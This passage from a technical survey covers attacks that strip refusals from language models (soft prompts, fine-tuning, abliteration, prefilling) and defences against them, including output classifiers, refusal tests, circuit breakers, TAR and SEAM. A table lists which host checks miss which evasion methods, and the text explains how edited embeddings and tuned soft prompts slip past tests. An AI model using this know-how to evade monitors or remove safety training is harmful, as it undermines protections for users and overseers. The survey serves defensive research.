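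Those rates look much worse in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rare. Suppose a host produces a million answers a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. The classifier would catch about 920 of those but also flag 4% of the 999,000 harmless answers, or nearly 40,000. Only about 2% of its flags would be correct. Blocking every flagged answer would annoy many innocent customers, and having people check every flag would be expensive.

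Repeated use makes the flags more informative. Suppose someone with a working soft prompt or fine-tuned model asks 20 harmful questions, and the host investigates any customer with at least five flags in 20 answers. At a 92% detection rate, that person would almost certainly be investigated. A customer with 20 harmless answers would have about a one in 1,000 chance of reaching five flags by mistake. This assumes that errors are independent, but someone who works in medicine or security may get repeated false flags because of the subject, so the real difference between the two customers' chances of being investigated would be smaller.

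The answer may also be hard to judge without the question. If the request arrived as vectors, the output classifier might receive only a list of quantities or a short confirmation. A host could restrict vector input to customers it knows, or require a readable version of the request, but it couldn't be sure that this version matched the vectors.

Classifiers also differ in what they flag as harmful. Yuan and colleagues found that a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark often flagged answers about gambling that Llama Guard 3 labeled safe. A published error rate therefore measures performance under one set of rules on one set of answers. People who try to evade a monitor may succeed more often than such rates suggest.

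An output classifier is more accurate when it sees the complete answer. When Yuan and colleagues applied Schwinn and colleagues' soft-prompt attack to Llama 2, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time if they counted agreeable openings as successes, but 74% of the time when classifiers judged the complete answers. A host that blocks every agreeable opening would therefore stop some answers that turn out to be harmless. But waiting for the complete answer delays a service that normally displays text as the model produces it.

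### Testing refusals before release

A host can also test a model before customers use it by sending it a fixed set of harmful requests and comparing its refusals with those of the approved version. A few dozen requests would be enough to reveal fine-tuning that removes most refusals. The test has to include any adapter that customers will use, since testing the base model alone doesn't show how the model behaves with the adapter.

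Detecting a small loss of safety takes many more requests. Suppose the approved model refuses 90% of the test requests and the tuned version refuses 2.6 percentage points fewer, the average drop that Taraghi and colleagues found after harmless training. Testing each model on a separate random set would take about 2,300 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both models the same requests would usually reduce the number needed.

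Taraghi and colleagues recommend checking each category of harm separately, because an average can hide a large loss in one category behind gains in others. They also recommend testing models after fine-tuning on harmless data. No file check would reveal weakened refusals in a tuned model that the host had approved.

A refusal test can't detect a soft prompt that customers add after the test. If they register the soft prompt in advance, the host can include it in the test, as it would an adapter. A refusal test can also miss an edited embedding table, because the model may refuse every test request and still comply when the edited token appears.

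### Screening training data

A provider that hosts fine-tuning could screen the customer's examples to catch an openly harmful data set, and even a few harmful examples among many harmless ones. At the rates estimated for Llama Guard 3, screening 5,000 examples, ten of them harmful, would produce about nine correct flags and 200 false ones. The provider would have to review every flagged example, because ten harmful examples can be enough to remove refusals.

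Screening training data can't catch examples that contain nothing harmful, such as the ten that Qi, Zeng and colleagues used to teach models to put obedience first. The provider therefore needs to test the tuned model as well as screen the data. If customers train a soft prompt or an adapter on their own copy of the model and upload only the result, the provider has no training data to screen.

The table assumes that a host runs each check. "Untested" means that no study described here tested the check on that method, so the expected result is based on how the check works.

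| Check | Soft prompt sent with a request | Soft vector stored in the embedding table | LoRA in a separate file | Merged LoRA, full fine-tuning or abliterated weights | Added code that alters embeddings or activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter on requests | May block the request, but misses the method | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Text or token numbers only | Excludes it | No | No | No | No |
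| Exact embedding-table check | Yes | Only with the original table as reference | No | Only if the table changed, with the original as reference | No |
| Hash of the main model file | No | Yes (untested) | No | Yes | No |
| Hashes or attestation of everything loaded | Only if the server loads it from a file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the code is included |
| Rerun with the approved model | Only if the recorded input omits it (untested) | Probably, when the token appears (untested) | Probably, unless the change is slight (untested) | Probably, unless the change is slight (untested) | Probably, when the code is active (untested) |
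| Output classifier | Catches many harmful answers | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Refusal test before release | Only if the test includes it | Only if the test includes the token | Yes, with the adapter loaded | Yes | Only if the code is active during the test |
| Screening of training data | Only if the host trains it | No | Only if the host trains it | Only if the host trains it; not for abliteration | No |

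## Training models to resist both methods

To protect a model after someone downloads it, the developer has to train resistance into its weights before release. Researchers have worked on keeping refusals intact when the input or activations change, and when the weights change, but few have worked on both at once.

### Adversarial training on embeddings

In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the model during training and updates its weights to withstand the attack. Searching for adversarial text at every step is very slow. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, attacked the embeddings instead. Take a harmful request *x*, a refusal *y* and a harmful answer *z*. Their method, CAT, first looks for a small change *δ* to the request's embeddings that makes *z* as probable as possible. It then adjusts the weights *θ*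 to minimise

−log *P*(*y* | *x* + *δ*; *θ*) + log *P*(*z* | *x* + *δ*; *θ*)

The first term falls as the refusal becomes more probable, and the second falls as the harmful answer becomes less probable. CAT also trains on ordinary conversations, because otherwise the model may learn to refuse everything. A variant called CAPO needs no such data, because its loss penalizes moving far from the original model.

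Both methods made models with 2 to 7 billion weights much harder to jailbreak with text, and used at least 299 times less computation than an earlier method that searched for adversarial text. The same training without the attacks gave no such benefit. One model, Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO, withstood every attack in the main tests. But those tests used only 40 requests, and zero successes in 40 is compatible with a true success rate of about 7%. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that their models refused requests phrased as commands but answered the same requests phrased politely, because the models had partly learned the grammar of the training examples.

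These results don't show that the models can resist a soft prompt. CAT moves each existing embedding by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length, whereas a soft prompt adds new vectors with no limit on where they lie.

Training on embedding attacks isn't always the better way to make a model resist text attacks, either. *SecPO* (2026) compared it with training on fixed text attacks to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist prompt injection. Injections succeeded 1.8% of the time after training on text, and between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time after training on six versions of the embedding attack. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a compromise called MixAT, which trains on embedding attacks plus some text attacks and has a similar running time.

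### Defences that work on activations

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea inside the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues changed the activations at four layers to make a harmful answer likely, then trained the model to refuse anyway. They combined this with embedding attacks on Llama 3. When an attacker supplied the opening of the answer, the attack succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training, and 6.8% after the combined method. The combined method also lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%. The true attack success rates may be lower, since the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the answers their automatic grader counted as successes were harmless. They tested six attacks, none of which was a soft prompt.

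Circuit breakers target the internal activations that lead to harmful text rather than a particular attack, on the idea that any successful attack has to produce those activations. The trainer runs harmful text through the model and makes its activations perpendicular to the original model's. On ordinary text, the trainer keeps the two sets of activations close together. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reported that this lowered Llama 3's average compliance with harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten test conditions and barely changed its conversation score.

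The ten conditions included soft prompts, whose success rate fell from 80.4% to 9.6%. Schwinn and Geisler later raised the 9.6% to 100%. They found that after the original kind of attack, the model often gave the agreeable opening and then repeated a meaningless character. They also point out that in other fields, attacks with unlimited control over a continuous input normally succeed every time, so a claim to have stopped them deserves suspicion.

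Their attack also reached 100% on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral models without circuit breakers. Because it reached 100% on every model, the test can't show whether the defence at least made the attack take more time or compute.

### Defences against fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. If *A*(*θ*) is the model after attack *A* has changed its weights, TAR looks for starting weights *θ* that minimise

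*λ*₁ × average over attacks *A* of *L*ₛ(*A*(*θ*)) + *λ*₂ × *L*ᵣ(*θ*)

Here *L*ₛ measures how unsafe the attacked model is, *L*ᵣ measures how much general ability the unattacked model has lost, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ weight the two terms. The trainer fine-tunes a temporary copy on harmful data, computes the gradient of *L*ₛ on that copy, and applies it to the original weights. This gradient is approximate, because computing it exactly would require backpropagating through the whole simulated attack.

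The results depended heavily on the choice of *L*ₛ. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to keep the attacker's loss high, the model learned to make that loss spike in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. For hazardous knowledge, they instead rewarded the attacked copy for spreading its predictions widely over possible next tokens, which hindered the attacker throughout the simulated run. For refusals, they rewarded the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

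TAR was much better at suppressing hazardous knowledge than at preserving refusals. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, the TAR model averaged 35.2% after 26 kinds of fine-tuning, compared with 70.5% for an undefended model and 25% for guessing. On harmful requests, the average attack success rate after fine-tuning was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 chat model. The TAR model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues explicitly excluded attacks through the input from their threat model.

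Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, took a different approach with SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and *g*ₒ the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. A fine-tuning step of size *η* moves the weights by −*η* × *g*ₕ, so the ordinary loss changes by about

−*η* × (*g*ₕ · *g*ₒ)

SEAM trains the model so that the gradients of the harmful and ordinary losses point in opposing directions. Their dot product is then negative, so a fine-tuning step that lowers the harmful loss raises the ordinary loss. For example, if both gradients have length 2, their cosine similarity is −0.5 and the step size is 0.1, one step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.4 and raises the ordinary loss by about 0.2. SEAM also raises the harmful loss before the attack, so the attacker needs more steps and does more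 damage to the model's ordinary performance.

On Llama 2, mild fine-tuning attacks left refusals largely in place, while the strongest lowered the model's average score on general ability tests from about 51% to below 30%, close to guessing on some tests. Fine-tuning for harmless tasks still worked normally. But a soft prompt can't trigger this collapse, because the collapse depends on moving the weights along the harmful gradient and a soft prompt leaves them unchanged.

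### Stronger fine-tuning attacks

TamperBench tested whether defences like these survive a determined attacker. Hossain and colleagues attacked five defended versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had released, including ones with circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and TAR. They also applied seven defences to three models with 8 billion weights each. No defence withstood full-strength attacks.

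The released TAR model did best. Its worst StrongREJECT score was 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88, and it refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious fine-tuning, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But even before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Guessing would give about 0.10, because the questions have up to ten options. Part of the drop came from failing to follow the answer format, and the score rose to 0.24 when a language model graded the answers by their content. StrongREJECT also gives lower scores to vague answers, so some of TAR's apparent safety may be lost ability.

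Hossain and colleagues applied several defences themselves. Two of these, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09 and did not stop the attacks. The drop with CTRL may not be due to the defence itself, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data caused a similar one. Four others, including Booster, changed the average score after malicious fine-tuning by no more than 0.04 on two of the three models.

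Some of these defences were meant for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried short fine-tuning runs on mostly harmless data. After they searched for good defence settings, Booster lowered the StrongREJECT score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 against this weaker attack. The two defences they tuned this way never lowered the score below 0.82 against the strong attack. Such a defence might still help providers of hosted fine-tuning, who can limit how long customers train and what data they use.

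### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM with abliteration and with prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. On three sets of harmful requests, abliteration raised a SEAM-trained Llama 3.1's compliance from 2% or less to 73%, 96% and 93%. SEAM offers so little protection here because abliteration changes the weights in a direction calculated from activations, which need not be related to the gradient *g*ₕ. The model didn't collapse, and its MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

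TAR resisted the attack better. Compliance rose from 5% to 26% on the first set of requests and from 4% to 62% on the second. The result on the third set is harder to interpret, because the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same test, and the TAR model already complied with 29% before the attack. Kuo and colleagues trained this TAR model themselves, and it too had lost a lot of ability, scoring 47.4% on MMLU compared with 68.0% for the original model.

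The abliteration rates count a request as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. Someone who kept only one edited model would succeed less often. With a single edit chosen on separate requests, the SEAM model complied with 58%, 84% and 8% of requests in the three sets. Prefilling had less effect, with at most 10% compliance from SEAM on the 8-billion-weight model, although it reached 34% on a small Qwen model.

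Kuo and colleagues then tried their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, ART lowered abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%. On Llama 3.1, it lowered abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65%. Combining ART with TAR gave success rates of 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning, compared with 83% and 50.4% for TAR alone. These are improvements, but an attacker would still succeed on a large share of requests.

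The same comparison casts doubt on SEAM as a defence against fine-tuning. When a tenth of the training examples were harmful, fine-tuning succeeded on 73.4% of requests against SEAM and on 76.6% without a defence. SEAM's developers had tested it on similar mixtures of harmful and harmless data and reported harmfulness scores below 10%. The two teams used different models, training data and measures, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

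### Whether resistance to one method carries over

Let *H*(*θ*, *s*) be how often a model with weights *θ* complies with harmful requests when it receives soft prompt *s*. The model resists fine-tuning if *H*(*θ* + *Δ*, no soft prompt) stays low for every weight change *Δ* that the attacker has the resources to make. It resists soft prompts if *H*(*θ*, *s*) stays low for every *s*. A developer can satisfy either condition without having tested the other.

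A model that resisted every possible weight change would also resist soft prompts, because a soft prompt can be turned into a weight change. Yang and colleagues did this by storing a soft vector in the embedding table under an ordinary token. TAR is far from resisting every weight change, because it trains against only a sample of fine-tuning runs. Resisting every soft prompt wouldn't guarantee resistance to fine-tuning, which can make changes that no soft prompt can.

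Most of the evidence comes from testing a defence against a method it wasn't trained to resist. In the table, CRL is a defence related to circuit breakers and is aimed at attacks through text and embeddings.

| Defence | Trained to resist | Tested with | With the defence | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Harmful output by any route | Fine-tuning (Tamirisa and colleagues) | 84.8% success | 72.5% |
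| CRL | Text and embedding attacks | Harmful fine-tuning (Hossain and colleagues) | StrongREJECT 0.85 | 0.85 |
| ART | Abliteration | Fine-tuning (Kuo and colleagues) | 76.8% success | 76.6% |
| SEAM | Fine-tuning | Abliteration (Kuo and colleagues) | 73% success | 85% |
| TAR | Fine-tuning | Abliteration (Kuo and colleagues) | 26% success | 85% |

The first two rows suggest that training a model to resist input attacks gives it little or no protection against fine-tuning. TAR did give some protection against other kinds of attack, perhaps because it weakened the model's ability to answer at all. The table has no results for TAR or SEAM against soft prompts. Tests with abliteration and prefilling only partly fill that gap, since abliteration changes the weights or activations and prefilling uses ordinary tokens.

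TamperBench comes closest to a joint test, because Hossain and colleagues ran both soft prompts and fine-tuning on the same defended models. But they used only one soft-prompt configuration, and the circuit-breaker results show that results from an untuned soft prompt can be very misleading. No published study appears to have carefully tuned both methods against the same defended models. Until one does, developers shouldn't treat a good result against fine-tuning as evidence about soft prompts.

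### Removing knowledge instead of suppressing it

All these defences are meant to stop an attacker from drawing out something the model has already learned. Undoing the model's refusals doesn't help the attacker much if the model lacks the knowledge, but unlearning often fails to remove that knowledge.

Sheshadri and colleagues used one unlearning method to lower a model's score on a test of hazardous biology from 62.5% to about 37%. They then fine-tuned the model repeatedly on just two examples, and the score returned to 63%. Two examples couldn't have taught the model the answers to a test that long, so the weights must have kept most of the knowledge. Across their experiments, this relearning closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models, compared with 59.9% when they added latent adversarial training to the unlearning. This is some evidence that training against activation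 attacks gives modest protection against fine-tuning.

Filtering the pretraining data avoids the problem because the model never learns the dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data with text related to biological threats removed. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text over 10,000 steps, and showed no measured loss of unrelated abilities. That is roughly 2,000 books' worth of text, whereas two examples were enough to undo unlearning. Supplying that much specialist text is also much harder than writing ten requests with agreeable openings.

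The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in their context, for example through a search tool. This is a serious limit of filtering as a defense for agents with web access. A soft prompt could also supply a short answer, but the person training it would already need to know that answer.

Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it can't repair an existing model, and a filter can miss relevant documents. Filtering suits subjects that depend on specific facts. It would probably be less effective against harassment or fraud, which rely mostly on general writing ability, or hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

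Other teams also need to test the result. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that developers of tampering defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defences have lasted several hundred steps in outside tests. Hossain and colleagues did not themselves test filtered models.

### Soft prompts as a defence

The earlier toy case shows how a defensive soft prompt, like those that Zheng and colleagues trained, might work against an attacker's. The request had a refusal reading of +2, and the attacker's vector contributed −6. Add a defensive vector that contributes +6 and receives a tenth of the attention. If the attacker's vector receives a share *a*, the reading becomes

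(0.9 − *a*) × 2 + 0.1 × 6 − 6*a* = 2.4 − 8*a*

The attacker now needs 30% of the attention instead of 25%. That is harder, but an attacker who can train with the defensive vector in place can aim for 30% from the start.

A host can add a defensive soft prompt to every request, and customers who send only text can't remove it. Someone who downloads the model receives the soft prompt as a separate file, if at all, and can run the model without loading it. The developer could instead fine-tune the model to behave as if the soft prompt were always present, but further fine-tuning could remove that protection.
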